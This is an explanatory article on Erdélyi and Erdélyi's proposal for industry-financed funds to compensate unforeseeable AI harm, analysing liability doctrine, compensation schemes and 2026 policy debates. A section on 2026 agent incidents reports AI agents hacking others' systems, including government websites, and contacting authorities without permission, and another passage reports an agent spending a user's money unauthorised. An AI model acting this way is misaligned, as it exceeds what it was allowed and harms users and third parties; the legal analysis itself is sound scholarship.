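# The AI Liability Puzzle: Erdélyi and Erdélyi's Proposal for a Fund to Compensate AI Harm

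## Liability law and compensation funds before the paper

The AI liability puzzle is the problem of deciding who, if anyone, must pay when an artificial intelligence system causes harm that nobody expected. Olivia Erdélyi, a legal scholar at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, and Gábor Erdélyi, of its School of Mathematics and Statistics, set it out most fully in *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (2021). They proposed that the AI industry at least partly finance a fund for people whose lawsuits would be hopeless, or too uncertain or costly to bring. Lawyers had already been writing about liability for AI software since at least 1993, and governments had been running compensation funds for even longer.

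### Who pays when a bank's AI system discriminates

In one of the cases Erdélyi and Erdélyi use to introduce the problem, a bank uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan, and the system unexpectedly and illegally discriminates against some customers. The bank may have to compensate them, and it wants the company that supplied the system to reimburse it. Who ends up paying depends on which branch of law applies.

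Contract law governs claims between the bank and its supplier. Erdélyi and Erdélyi take as their model the United Nations convention on international sales of goods, under which a party that fails to perform is liable (legally responsible for the harm, usually by paying for it) whether or not it was at fault. Two rules limit this liability. The bank could recover only losses that the supplier foresaw, or should have foreseen, when they made the contract. And the supplier would escape liability if it proved that an unforeseeable, unavoidable and insurmountable obstacle beyond its control caused the failure (force majeure).

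The customers have no contract with the supplier. They can sue the bank under whatever statute forbids the discrimination, and they might try to sue the supplier in tort. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can claim damages. The claimant must first show causation, usually by showing that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. That test alone is far too broad, because it would also count the bank's founders as a cause of the harm, since without them there would have been no loan application. Courts everywhere therefore add further limits.

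In negligence, the most familiar tort, the claimant must also show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes express this as a formula from a 1947 judgment by Judge Learned Hand. A defendant who skips a precaution is negligent if P × L > B, where P is the probability of the harm, L is the size of the loss and B is the cost of preventing it. Suppose an audit of the lending system would cost $20,000, and without it there is a 5% chance of $1 million in harm. The expected harm is $50,000, more than the cost of the audit, so skipping it is negligent. If the audit cost $80,000, skipping it would not be negligent. Courts in some other common law countries, where judges have built up much of the law case by case, also weigh the social usefulness of the activity (U), so the test becomes P × L > B + U. Both tests require at least a rough estimate of P, which is hard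 to make for a harm nobody has thought of.

Foreseeability is the requirement that a reasonable person could have anticipated the harm, or at least its type. Abungu (2026), writing about negligence and autonomous AI agents, gives the traditional reason that it would be unfair to hold someone liable for a freak accident.

Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. It usually applies to a source of danger, such as an animal, a motor vehicle, a hazardous activity or a defective product. Erdélyi and Erdélyi deny that strict liability solves the problem of unexpected AI harm, because they think every kind of liability depends on foreseeability.

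Criminal law helps the bank's customers least. Its main purpose is to punish, and a prosecutor must usually prove a guilty state of mind as well as a guilty act. That state of mind can range from intent, through recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk), to gross negligence. A manager who did not suspect that the system discriminated would be hard to convict, and a conviction would not by itself compensate anyone.

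### Four earlier positions

Most of the writers the Erdélyis were responding to had cars and robots in mind, and mostly American law. They disagreed about how much of that law needed to change.

F. Patrick Hubbard, a tort scholar at the University of South Carolina, wanted the least change. In *Sophisticated Robots* (2015), he argued that the American system already strikes "an appropriate balance" between innovation and liability for personal injury, and he criticised proposals for fundamental change, including no-fault insurance and immunity for manufacturers. The Erdélyis cite a 2016 book chapter in which he reached the same conclusion. He was writing about physical injury by large, mobile machines, so his conclusion does not necessarily apply to a lending system.

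N. A. Greenblatt also preferred existing rules, but wanted courts to rely on negligence. According to Erdélyi and Erdélyi's summary of a 2016 magazine article, Greenblatt worried that product liability suits over complicated cars would be expensive and bring settlements, recalls and punitive damages. Greenblatt proposed that courts treat a self-driving car as they would a car with a human driver, and expected this to give carmakers more legal certainty and leave room for market pressures such as reputation.

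David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown, moved furthest from fault-based liability, though for a narrower group of accidents than brief summaries of his work suggest. In *Machines Without Principals* (2014), he argued that product liability law could deal with most driverless car crashes, including many that engineers cannot explain, because a court can infer a defect from a recurring failure. He cited Toyota, some of whose cars accelerated suddenly because of a defect that engineers had not specifically identified. There were many similar complaints, an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million in one case, and the company moved to settle hundreds of others.

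Vladeck worried about one-off accidents. He imagined a pedestrian who darts in front of a driverless car programmed to avoid hitting people above all else. The car could swerve into a wall or brake hard, but it brakes gently and hits her. No component has failed, and she would struggle to prove that a better design was available. Vladeck proposed strict liability "completely uncoupled from notions of fault" for accidents like this, which nobody can reasonably trace to manufacture or design. Courts would in effect compel the industry to insure the public. He argued that an injured person who did nothing wrong should not bear the loss, that companies could spread it through their prices, and that both sides would save the cost of litigating questions with no good answer. He also thought a predictable rule would be better for innovation. He was less sure who should pay, and suggested it might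 be the manufacturer, all the firms that helped to build the car, or even the car itself, as a legal person carrying its own insurance.

Vladeck conceded that this group of accidents might be empty. The same uncertainty applies to any fund for harm that ordinary liability rules cannot reach, since nobody knows how many claims it would receive.

Curtis Karnow, a California judge, was the most pessimistic about existing doctrine. In *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence* (2013), he judged negligence and strict liability "likely insufficient" to make the companies that sell or use autonomous robots liable, and he saw foreseeability as the main difficulty. As Erdélyi and Erdélyi report his argument, a robot can interact with messy surroundings in such complex ways that its actions and the resulting harm may not be foreseeable in the legal sense. But Karnow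 defined autonomy so strictly that even the armed drones of the time didn't qualify, so his doubts were about machines well beyond most of those then in use.

The Erdélyis accepted much of Karnow's diagnosis. They shared Hubbard's reluctance to upset the balance that courts had struck, and they rejected blanket strict liability for AI. Holding all of these views, they had to look outside the courts for money to compensate people harmed by AI.

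### Two older alternatives to lawsuits

No-fault insurance replaces litigation altogether. Erdélyi and Erdélyi describe such schemes but do not name New Zealand's accident compensation scheme, although they worked there. It dates from 1974 and pays people who suffer personal injury by accident, whoever was to blame. Employers, workers and motor vehicle users finance it through levies that vary with risk. People who drive more, for example, pay more through fuel tax. In return for compensation, injured people give up the right to sue for compensatory damages over any injury the scheme covers. The scheme does not pay for property damage, and it would pay nothing to the rejected loan applicants.

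No-fault schemes pay sooner and cost less to administer than litigation because nobody has to investigate blame. Erdélyi and Erdélyi hold that such schemes also promote carelessness, since people take less care when someone else bears the cost of harm, a problem economists call moral hazard. They cite a treatise on tort law for this but no accident figures, and levies that rise with risk, like New Zealand's, ought to reduce the effect somewhat. They also object that tight budgets lead to arbitrary restrictions and partial payment, whereas a successful lawsuit would bring full compensation. Administrators can adjust awards to the circumstances, or let the insurer recover money from the wrongdoer, but then somebody has to find out how the injury happened, which uses up much of the saving. Some critics therefore want no-fault insurance to supplement tort law rather than replace it.

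A victim compensation fund gives people an alternative to suing but still lets them choose to go to court. The United States Congress created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund less than two weeks after the 2001 attacks to protect the airline industry. Injured people and bereaved families could claim without proving fault, but anyone who filed a claim gave up the right to sue for damages over the attacks. The oil company BP funded a similar scheme, the Gulf Coast Claims Facility, after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

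Funds of this kind are flexible because their designers can fit them to one set of claims. They also tend to pay faster than courts, and claimants keep more of the money because they spend less on lawyers. But someone has to build each fund from nothing, and Erdélyi and Erdélyi think this can be a far greater administrative burden than using the courts. Claimants also lose the power to demand a defendant's documents, as well as a public hearing, which matters a great deal to some victims. Funds may also weaken deterrence. Patrick Hall, a critic of the Gulf Coast facility, feared that relieving polluters of full liability would make further disasters more likely.

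### Tracy Pearl's fund for self-driving car crashes

The legal scholar Tracy Pearl quoted that objection and designed a fund to answer it. *Compensation at the Crossroads* (Pearl 2019) proposed the fund for people hurt by self-driving cars in the United States. The Erdélyis modeled their proposal on hers and on the funds that protect bank depositors and other customers of financial firms. Pearl wanted a fund to give the courts time, because she expected them to need many years, possibly decades, to work out how negligence and product liability apply to a car controlled by an algorithm. In the meantime, victims would otherwise not know whether they could recover anything, and manufacturers would not know what they might owe.

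The conference version of *Compensation at the Crossroads* proposes that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, run the fund. A tax on the sale of each fully autonomous vehicle would finance it, split equally between buyer and seller on the reasoning that both benefit from the technology. Pearl borrowed this approach from the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which draws on a small tax on childhood vaccines. If the fund paid out about $2 billion a year, the tax would be roughly $270 per car at annual sales of 7.4 million, a forecast for 2040, or $800 at sales of 2.5 million. Pearl calls these calculations "extremely speculative", and they are, because they keep the payout at $2 billion however many cars are on the road.

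The fund would cover only deaths and injuries caused by fully autonomous vehicles. Pearl excluded partly automated cars because their crashes are more likely to be the driver's fault, and excluded property damage because the number of claims could overwhelm or bankrupt the fund.

Every victim would have to file a claim with the fund and wait for its offer before going to court. Victims could refuse the offer and sue. If they accepted it, they would give up the right to sue the car's manufacturer, designer or programmer, but could still sue others who had contributed to the crash, such as a human driver or a construction company. Erdélyi and Erdélyi report that Pearl's compensation would be "full", but the conference version of *Compensation at the Crossroads* promises compensation only for economic losses and lets the administrators decide whether to pay for pain and suffering, and how much.

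Unusually for a tax, manufacturers could opt out, but then victims would sue them. Those that joined would have to share data with the regulator and take part in a design improvement programme. This answers Hall's worry, because the regulator could require, as a condition of continued protection, that a manufacturer issue a security patch or repair a design flaw within a set time. How well this would work depends on how willing the regulator was to enforce its conditions, since expelling a large carmaker would send all of its victims back to court.

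Pearl's fund would pay for a qualifying crash whether or not the harm was foreseeable or a court could have found someone liable. Totaro and Raso (2025) revived the idea in *Navigating the future*, written for the Brookings Institution in April 2025. They proposed that Congress set up a fund for victims of autonomous vehicle accidents and suggested that manufacturers might contribute according to the miles their vehicles drive.

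Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019) first posted their proposal on the preprint server arXiv in November 2019. They presented a short version in New York in February 2020 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, and published the long version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in April 2021. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020) had called the legal risks of AI "incalculable", but the 2021 version used the more cautious phrase "difficult to calculate with confidence".

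## The 2020 argument that some AI harm leaves no one liable

Erdélyi and Erdélyi build the case for their fund in four steps:

1. Every kind of legal liability depends on foreseeability.
2. Some AI systems fail in ways, or cause kinds of harm, that nobody could have foreseen in the legal sense.
3. So some people suffer harm for which no one is liable (a liability gap).
4. Since nobody can predict how courts will handle these cases, companies hesitate to invest in AI and the public hesitates to trust it.

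A system can raise this problem without acting on its own. A lending program, for example, could do so even if a bank employee approved every loan. The Erdélyis claim only that some systems raise the problem. They compare legal principles across countries without going into the case law, partly because the American precedents on robots predate machine learning.

### Whether all liability depends on foreseeability

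The first step is easiest to check in contract law, because the UN sales convention makes both damages (Article 74) and the force majeure excuse (Article 79) depend on foreseeability. But in the lending example, a flaw in the supplier's own software may not count as an obstacle beyond its control, so Article 79 might not excuse the supplier even if nobody foresaw the flaw. Erdélyi and Erdélyi regard contract as the least troublesome field because companies can write their own terms. A supplier could promise to pay even for unforeseeable failures and charge a higher price.

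Negligence law also leaves some harm with no one liable. Courts in some countries hold that a defendant did not legally cause a harm that came from a freak combination of events. Others hold that the defendant had no duty to guard against a harm it could not foresee.

Strict liability is harder to fit into this argument. Erdélyi and Erdélyi reason that the law imposes it on people who create a danger they can control, and that nobody can control a danger without recognising it. English law partly supports this reasoning. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent from a tannery had seeped into a water company's borehole. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected a strict liability claim because nobody could have foreseen the pollution when the spills happened.

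Judges can impose liability for harm that nobody could have foreseen, but they are uneasy about it. In *Beshada v Johns-Manville* (1982), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that asbestos companies could be strictly liable for failing to warn of a danger even if nobody could have known about it at the time. Two years later, the same court limited that ruling to the circumstances of the case.

Even ordinary strict liability requires less foresight than the argument assumes. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger, whose owner in many jurisdictions is responsible for anyone it hurts. The owner can be expected to know that tigers are dangerous, but does not have to foresee how this one will get out or whom it will attack. A company is in a similar position if it knows that its AI agents (systems that carry out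 tasks with little supervision) sometimes exceed their instructions.

Employers can also be liable for harm they did not foresee, because they are vicariously liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. This doctrine is hard to apply directly to AI, because the employee must first have committed a wrong, often negligence, and software cannot be negligent. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) borrows part of the doctrine by analogy. An employer is usually not liable for an employee who abandons the job for private ends. Yao would likewise release the user when an AI agent departs from the task the user set, and would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design, even if neither of them foresaw what the agent would do.

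When Erdélyi and Erdélyi discuss statutes and crimes, they sometimes count the legislature's foresight instead of the defendant's. A person who breaks a statute is normally liable only for the kind of harm that its drafters wanted to prevent. Most crimes require the offender to have foreseen the harm. For those that don't, Erdélyi and Erdélyi argue that the legislature must have foreseen it when it created the offence. But if the legislature's foresight is enough, a legislature that expects AI to go wrong in surprising ways can pass a law making companies pay. Liability would still depend on foreseeability in a loose sense, and there would be no gap in liability. For the argument to work, liability must require that the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and strict liability does not always require this.

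Rane (2026), who writes about a "foreseeability paradox" in AI harm, also finds foreseeability in tort, criminal, contract and administrative law. This supports the Erdélyis' view that the concept is widespread, but it does not show that foreseeability is a condition of every legal claim.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi anticipate the suggestion that AI companies should be strictly liable. They object that this would bypass the foreseeability requirement in a way that is inconsistent with legal doctrine, upset a balance that the law has reached over time, and stifle innovation. The first objection implies that the law can hold someone liable without foreseeability, so the dispute is about whether it should. Erdélyi and Erdélyi also note that English courts sometimes stretch the duty of care until liability is almost inevitable.

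Erdélyi and Erdélyi object to a rule that treats all AI as dangerous. They allow for strict liability standards that take AI's social benefits into account. They don't estimate how much innovation a blanket rule would prevent, and they compare its effects with those of an "ideal, hypothetical alternative", a hard standard for any real rule to meet.

### Wolves, ostriches and coloured glasses

The second step is about technology. Engineers usually choose which features of the data an older machine learning system will use. A deep learning system, which is a neural network with many layers, finds its own features, so its designers have less control over what it relies on. Erdélyi and Erdélyi think neural networks typically pose the greatest difficulty and logic-based models the least, although much depends on the particular design. They give three examples from other researchers' work.

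In the first, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin trained a classifier on ten pictures of wolves and ten of huskies. They deliberately chose wolf pictures with snow in the background and husky pictures without it. The classifier relied on the snow, so it labelled huskies in snow as wolves and wolves without snow as huskies.

In the second example, Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered pictures in ways people could not see, and a deep learning system then classified a school bus and a pyramid as ostriches. In the third, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues fooled a face recognition system with a pair of glasses. The colourful frames covered informative parts of the face and added misleading patterns, and the system often made mistakes while reporting high confidence. The glasses example appears in the 2019 preprint and the 2021 article, but not in the conference paper.

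None of these experiments shows a harm that nobody could have foreseen. The wolf researchers planted the flaw themselves, and anyone who trains a classifier on twenty pictures should expect it to make mistakes. The other two are deliberate attacks, so the attacker is the obvious person to sue, and a company's liability would depend on whether it should have guarded against such attacks. All three experiments had also been public for about three years or more when the Erdélyis first posted their argument, so by then a developer could hardly have called such failures unforeseeable.

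Erdélyi and Erdélyi give no example of a harm that was unforeseeable when it happened. Nobody could describe a future one in advance, but there could be past cases. They conclude only that it is "conceivable" that some AI systems fail in ways too complex to anticipate.

### The type of harm and its exact course

A surprising error can also cause harm that the law treats as foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh had left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion that nobody could have expected burned him badly. The House of Lords still held the workmen's employer liable, because burns from a lamp were a foreseeable type of injury. Erdélyi and Erdélyi accept this principle, writing that a defendant needs to have been able to foresee "at least the type of harm", but it counts against them in their own example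 of a bank's lending system. The bank may have no idea that the system will treat postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity, but unlawful discrimination is a well-known risk of deciding who gets a loan.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the type of harm. Financial loss caused by an AI agent is nearly always foreseeable, but an agent misreading one particular web page and paying a stranger almost never is. Abungu argues in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that developers should not escape liability just because the path from their system to the injury was new, complex or obscure, and wants courts to use broad categories when they decide whether a developer owed a duty of care. Abungu would still have courts inquire in detail into whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote, and some claimants would lose at those later stages.

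The legal scholar Anat Lior takes a similar view of alignment failures, in which an AI system pursues something its developers or users did not intend. According to Yao, Lior argues that such failures are foreseeable as a class even if individual ones are not. Yao agrees that this helps to establish a duty of care, but points out that it does not settle how a court should divide the blame between developer and user. In Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Lior also acknowledges that AI makes foreseeability and causation less clear.

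Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, blames "technological exceptionalism" for the belief that existing law cannot handle AI's unpredictability, and observes that human decisions are imperfect too. A haulage company knows that drivers make mistakes, even though it cannot predict which ones a new driver will make.

The second step has a stronger version, in which interactions among a system's parts could produce entirely new categories of harm. Erdélyi and Erdélyi cite two legal scholars, Woodrow Barfield and Ryan Calo, for this possibility. Describing such harm more broadly might not help the victim. But the examples of the wolves, ostriches and glasses are ordinary misclassifications, and do not show that such harm has occurred.

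Courts can sometimes attribute AI errors without difficulty. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026 and rejected the argument that users could check the answers themselves. Google could not have predicted every false summary, but the court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's business. The ruling concerned published statements, so it is a limited guide to claims for physical injury.

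### The agent incidents of 2026

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026, AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their most advanced models hacked into other people's systems, including government websites. Kahn describes other incidents in which an agent contacted public authorities without permission. These incidents did little damage, but the developer did not tell the governments concerned until months later. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from powerful open-source models, and Kahn cites a report that leading AI executives and researchers thought a major incident was inevitable.

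After these warnings, a developer would struggle to argue that hacking by an AI agent is an unforeseeable type of harm. But courts ask what a defendant could have foreseen when it acted, so an incident in 2026 does not make a decision made in 2021 careless. A general statement that AI is dangerous also does not make every new kind of injury foreseeable. And a claimant in negligence would still have to show that the developer took too little care. An article in Lawfare suggests that such care might include adequate training data and safeguards against known risks.

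Tying liability to foreseeability may also discourage developers from looking for risks, since any risk they find becomes foreseeable. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that tort law can be "actively perverse" in some respects, because society depends on the leading developers to discover the risks of their own systems. Ramakrishnan still defends negligence law, with qualifications, but wants the government or independent experts to investigate the risks as well.

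The debate in Washington was mostly about who should pay. Senior members of the Trump administration preferred existing liability law to new rules, but Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that few precedents settle who must pay for harm caused by a rogue agent or how careful its developer has to be. Yao explains that a California law prevents defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence in itself, though they could presumably still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

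Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's plan, as Roll Call described it, covers reckless design and deployment. Since recklessness requires a known risk, these rules would not help the victim of a harm that nobody foresaw. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

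Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the Senate that the common law was flexible enough for new situations, but that the need to prove intent could limit prosecutions for hacking. He also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. Of these ideas, his comes closest to covering the unforeseeable harm the Erdélyis describe. Some policymakers might instead prefer to reward companies for acting early by giving them immunity from liability, an approach described in ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025). This could deliberately create a liability gap.

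### Uncertainty, investment and unpaid victims

The fourth step does not follow directly from the third. If the law clearly made no one liable for unforeseeable AI harm, developers would know that they owed nothing. The uncertainty arises because a court might stretch the law to help a sympathetic victim, and Erdélyi and Erdélyi say that their fund would relieve companies of the fear of such rulings. Their case for the effect on investment rests on economic theory, including Kenneth Arrow's 1962 work on invention, and on Pearl's work on self-driving cars, but they give no figures on AI investment. They cite the pedestrian killed by an Uber test vehicle in Arizona in 2018 to support the effect on trust.

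Later evidence counts against the Erdélyis' stronger warning, that uncertainty about liability can shut down an entire emerging market. Eastland found Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines adopting AI agents in October 2026, while the question of liability was still open. This does not prove that uncertainty is harmless, since clearer rules might have made adoption faster or safer.

There is better evidence that people harmed by AI often receive no compensation. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied 1,060 incidents that volunteers had recorded in a public database before December 2024. They used a language model to read the reports and classify what happened afterwards, and its classifications matched human ones 87% of the time in a test on 200 incidents. Someone received compensation in 65 cases (6.13%), and someone began legal action in 176 (16.6%).

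These figures can't show that unforeseeability was the reason, because Xiao and colleagues did not record whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. Their data came mainly from news and other public sources, which miss private settlements, and many of the lawsuits had not finished. Some incidents may have involved no loss that a court would compensate, and some victims may have lacked the money to sue. In one successful claim, a Milan court awarded an entrepreneur €3,800 because Google's autocomplete suggestions had damaged his reputation. If anything, the study fits the Erdélyis' argument about foreseeability less well than their other reason for a fund, which is the cost and difficulty of going to court.

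### Adding social utility to the Hand formula

Erdélyi and Erdélyi also want to change negligence law for cases of foreseeable harm. American courts that use the Hand formula would find a defendant negligent only if P × L > B + U, where U is the economic and social utility of AI innovation. Courts elsewhere that already consider social utility would calculate it more formally. The 2019 preprint and the 2021 article both recommend this change. The conference paper mentions that some courts consider utility but does not recommend the change.

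Suppose a developer could prevent a 0.1% chance of a €5 million loss by spending €3,000. The expected harm is 0.001 × €5 million, or €5,000. This exceeds the €3,000 precaution, so under the ordinary formula the developer is negligent if it does nothing. Now suppose the system is also worth €4,000 to society. B + U is then €7,000, which exceeds the expected harm, so the developer isn't liable. If the accident happens, the victim bears the whole €5 million loss.

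This makes sense only if taking the precaution means society loses the €4,000. If the only effective precaution is to withdraw the system, society loses that benefit, the true cost of the precaution is €7,000, and the developer is right to carry on. But if the precaution is a safety test that leaves the system just as useful, society gets the €4,000 either way. A developer that skips the test saves €3,000 and causes €5,000 of expected harm, so the law has allowed a choice that leaves society €2,000 worse off.

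So U should include only the benefit lost by taking the precaution. If a test delayed the launch and cost the public €500 in lost benefits, the total would be €3,500 and the developer would still be negligent for skipping it. A court could count that €500 as part of the cost of the precaution, without adding a term to the formula. Erdélyi and Erdélyi do not draw this distinction. They admit that their version would need new methods for measuring AI's social utility and dividing it among developers. But they expect a formal calculation to be more consistent than judges' discretion.

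Their fund might not help the victim in this example. It would cover unforeseeable harm and claims too uncertain or costly to pursue, but here the harm was foreseeable, and the claim fails because the developer's conduct was lawful. The article's abstract describes the fund more broadly, as compensating claims that are "extremely hard or impossible" to pursue through the courts, which might include this one. If the fund did not cover the victim, the amendment would leave more people uncompensated than the ordinary Hand formula does.

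## The proposed guarantee schemes and later fund designs, 2020 to 2026

Erdélyi and Erdélyi call their proposed funds AI guarantee schemes, after the financial guarantee schemes that repay the customers of failed banks.

### How a financial guarantee scheme works

A bank lends out most of the money its customers deposit, so it cannot repay all of them at once. If many customers fear that it will fail, they may rush to withdraw their money, which can bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived. A deposit guarantee scheme gives them less reason to do so. Banks pay into a fund that repays the customers of a failed bank up to a limit, which in the European Union is normally €100,000 per person at each bank. Other schemes protect insurance policyholders and investors in a similar way.

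A financial guarantee scheme usually covers one part of the industry, raises at least some of its money there and has state backing. Governments expanded these schemes greatly after the global financial crisis. Erdélyi and Erdélyi consider them a successful way to preserve confidence in a market, and think AI needs the same kind of confidence. They rely on Pearl's fund for the details of their design, and on a survey of financial guarantees that Kevin Davis wrote for the Australian government in 2004. Davis wrote before the crisis, so his survey is not evidence of how well the schemes coped with it.

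### The Erdélyis' design choices

The Erdélyis propose several schemes, each for one sector. The schemes would cover unforeseeable harm and claims too uncertain or costly to take to court, whether they arose from a contract, a tort or, in some cases, a crime.

The Erdélyis want the schemes to be quasi-judicial, which in Pearl's classification means that a court or public agency runs the fund and the money comes from taxes or fines on those who would otherwise have to defend lawsuits. They prefer public funds to private ones because they want the schemes to serve wider policy goals, such as encouraging safe practices and reducing the inequality that AI may cause. Reducing inequality could take far more money than compensating victims, and they do not say how much to collect for it.

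Existing agencies would run the schemes, at least at first. A financial regulator might be responsible for lending systems and a road safety agency for driverless cars. The Erdélyis reason that each sector has its own rules and needs its own experts, and that using existing agencies is quicker than waiting for a global AI regulator. But an agency that had approved a system might have to decide whether anyone could have foreseen its failure. Davis warned against this kind of conflict of interest.

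The Erdélyis lean towards paying only for substantial losses, because they see a guarantee scheme as a backup. They give no figure for what counts as substantial. They mention caps on payments, means tests and making claimants bear part of the loss, but recommend none of these. A high threshold would exclude small losses even when many people suffer them. ARI describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs in February 2025 without his permission. If the same fault cost a million users that amount each, they would lose more than $31 million in total, but no individual loss would be substantial.

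Membership would probably be compulsory, whereas Pearl would let manufacturers opt out. In a voluntary scheme, the firms most likely to cause harm have the most to gain from joining. As safer firms leave, contributions rise, which drives out more of them. Economists call this adverse selection.

Firms would pay into the fund in advance. Collecting the money after an accident can be cheaper to administer, but it burdens firms when they may already be in trouble. Advance payment makes it more credible that the fund will have the money, and the Erdélyis expect companies to find it fairer. They acknowledge that the fund may then collect more than it needs, and that firms may become less careful once they have paid.

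In the abstracts of both the 2020 conference paper and the 2021 article, the Erdélyis propose that the AI industry pay at least part of the cost, which leaves room for public money. In the detailed design, they prefer that industry provide all the money, and that taxpayers and AI users contribute only if particular policy goals require it. They want the cost to fall on the companies whose behaviour they hope to change.

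Victims would follow a simple process to set out their grounds for compensation and, as in Pearl's fund, would give up the right to sue if they accepted an offer. The Erdélyis add appeals and dispute resolution. They leave open how much evidence a claimant would need and how to divide contributions between a company that develops a model and one that builds a product on it. They say they want to start a debate, and they do not offer a finished scheme for any country or industry.

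### What each firm should pay

A fund can charge every firm the same amount or charge each according to the harm it is expected to cause (risk-sensitive pricing). Equal contributions are simple and cheap to administer. The Erdélyis strongly favour risk-sensitive contributions, despite their complexity, because they are fairer and do more to prevent moral hazard.

Suppose a fund has three member firms and expects to pay out €6 million, €3 million and €1 million a year for harm caused by their respective systems. The first firm could halve its risk by spending €2 million a year on precautions. The table shows what each firm would pay if the fund had no other costs and collected only enough to cover its expected payouts.

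| Firm | Equal contributions, before | Equal contributions, after | Risk-sensitive, before | Risk-sensitive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €3.33m | €2.33m | €6m | €3m |
| Second | €3.33m | €2.33m | €3m | €3m |
| Third | €3.33m | €2.33m | €1m | €1m |
| Total | €10m | €7m | €10m | €7m |

The precaution costs €2 million and prevents €3 million of expected harm, so it is worth taking. Under equal contributions, however, the first firm spends €2 million and saves only €1 million, because the other two firms receive the rest of the benefit, so it does better by not taking the precaution. Under risk-sensitive pricing, it saves the full €3 million and comes out €1 million ahead.

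The problem gets worse as a fund gains members. If *n* firms contribute equally, a firm that reduces payouts by *r* saves only *r*/*n*. In a fund with thirty members, the same precaution would save the first firm €100,000.

Insurance can influence behaviour in this way when insurers can observe precautions. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, American insurers grade how strictly each community enforces model safety codes and set prices accordingly. This gives local governments a strong reason to adopt the codes.

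Whether a guarantee scheme makes firms less careful also depends on what they would have paid without it. If nobody would have been liable, the firm would have paid nothing, so even a rough risk-sensitive charge gives it more reason to take care. The scheme could make firms less careful when victims might have won their claims. If such a victim accepts the fund's offer, a careless firm escapes a judgment, and the Erdélyis' design does not let the fund recover the money from that firm. The Erdélyis do not discuss this difference between the two kinds of claim.

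### Why an AI injury is not like a bank deposit

The comparison with bank deposits has a weakness that the Erdélyis do not address. A deposit is a fixed, undisputed debt. When a bank fails, the scheme can read the amount from the bank's records, and the customer does not have to show why the bank failed. Someone injured by an AI system must prove the injury, put a value on it and trace it to the system. A deposit guarantee also makes bank failures less likely, because it discourages customers from rushing to withdraw their money. An AI fund may reassure the public, but that will not stop a lending system from discriminating. The Erdélyis do say that their schemes would mirror only "some aspects" of the financial ones.

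Oil pollution is a closer precedent. After the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, governments agreed to make shipowners strictly liable for spills and to set up an international compensation fund. The fund pays when the shipowner is not liable, cannot pay or owes less than the full damage. The money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. So an industry can finance compensation for harm for which no one is liable, but victims still have to show that the pollution came from a ship. Contributions based on the amount of oil a company receives are easy to calculate, but they give the company little reason to choose safer ships.

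The Erdélyis' risk-sensitive pricing is harder to carry out, because the fund would have to estimate harm that nobody could foresee. An insurer doesn't need to predict each accident if it knows how often accidents happen on average, but a new AI fund would have no claims history from which to calculate that average, and it would learn little from rare accidents. A firm with a 1% chance of a serious claim each year has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. A firm with twice that annual risk still has about an 82% chance, so the fund could barely tell the two apart after ten years without a claim.

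The Erdélyis suggest borrowing the methods that financial regulators use to assess risk. Those regulators can examine a bank's loans and capital, but it is unclear what an AI regulator would examine. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, is more optimistic. The United States government has for years required insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks. This would help with disasters that someone can describe in advance, but much less with a kind of harm that nobody has thought of.

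Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that some private insurers have started to exclude AI risks from their policies, while specialist insurers and start-ups see an opportunity to fill the gap. These exclusions strengthen the case for a fund, but they also suggest that the risks would be hard for a fund to price.

The Erdélyis suggest that contributions could be based on the compensation victims could obtain in court. This would raise too little to pay the claims at the centre of their argument. Suppose a firm's system causes two losses of €1 million each. One victim has a 30% chance of winning in court, and the other has no chance because the harm was unforeseeable. The expected court awards come to €300,000, but a fund that fully compensated both victims would pay €2 million. Contributions could instead be based on what a court would award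 if somebody were liable. That would give the size of each payment, but the fund would still need to estimate how often unforeseeable harm will occur.

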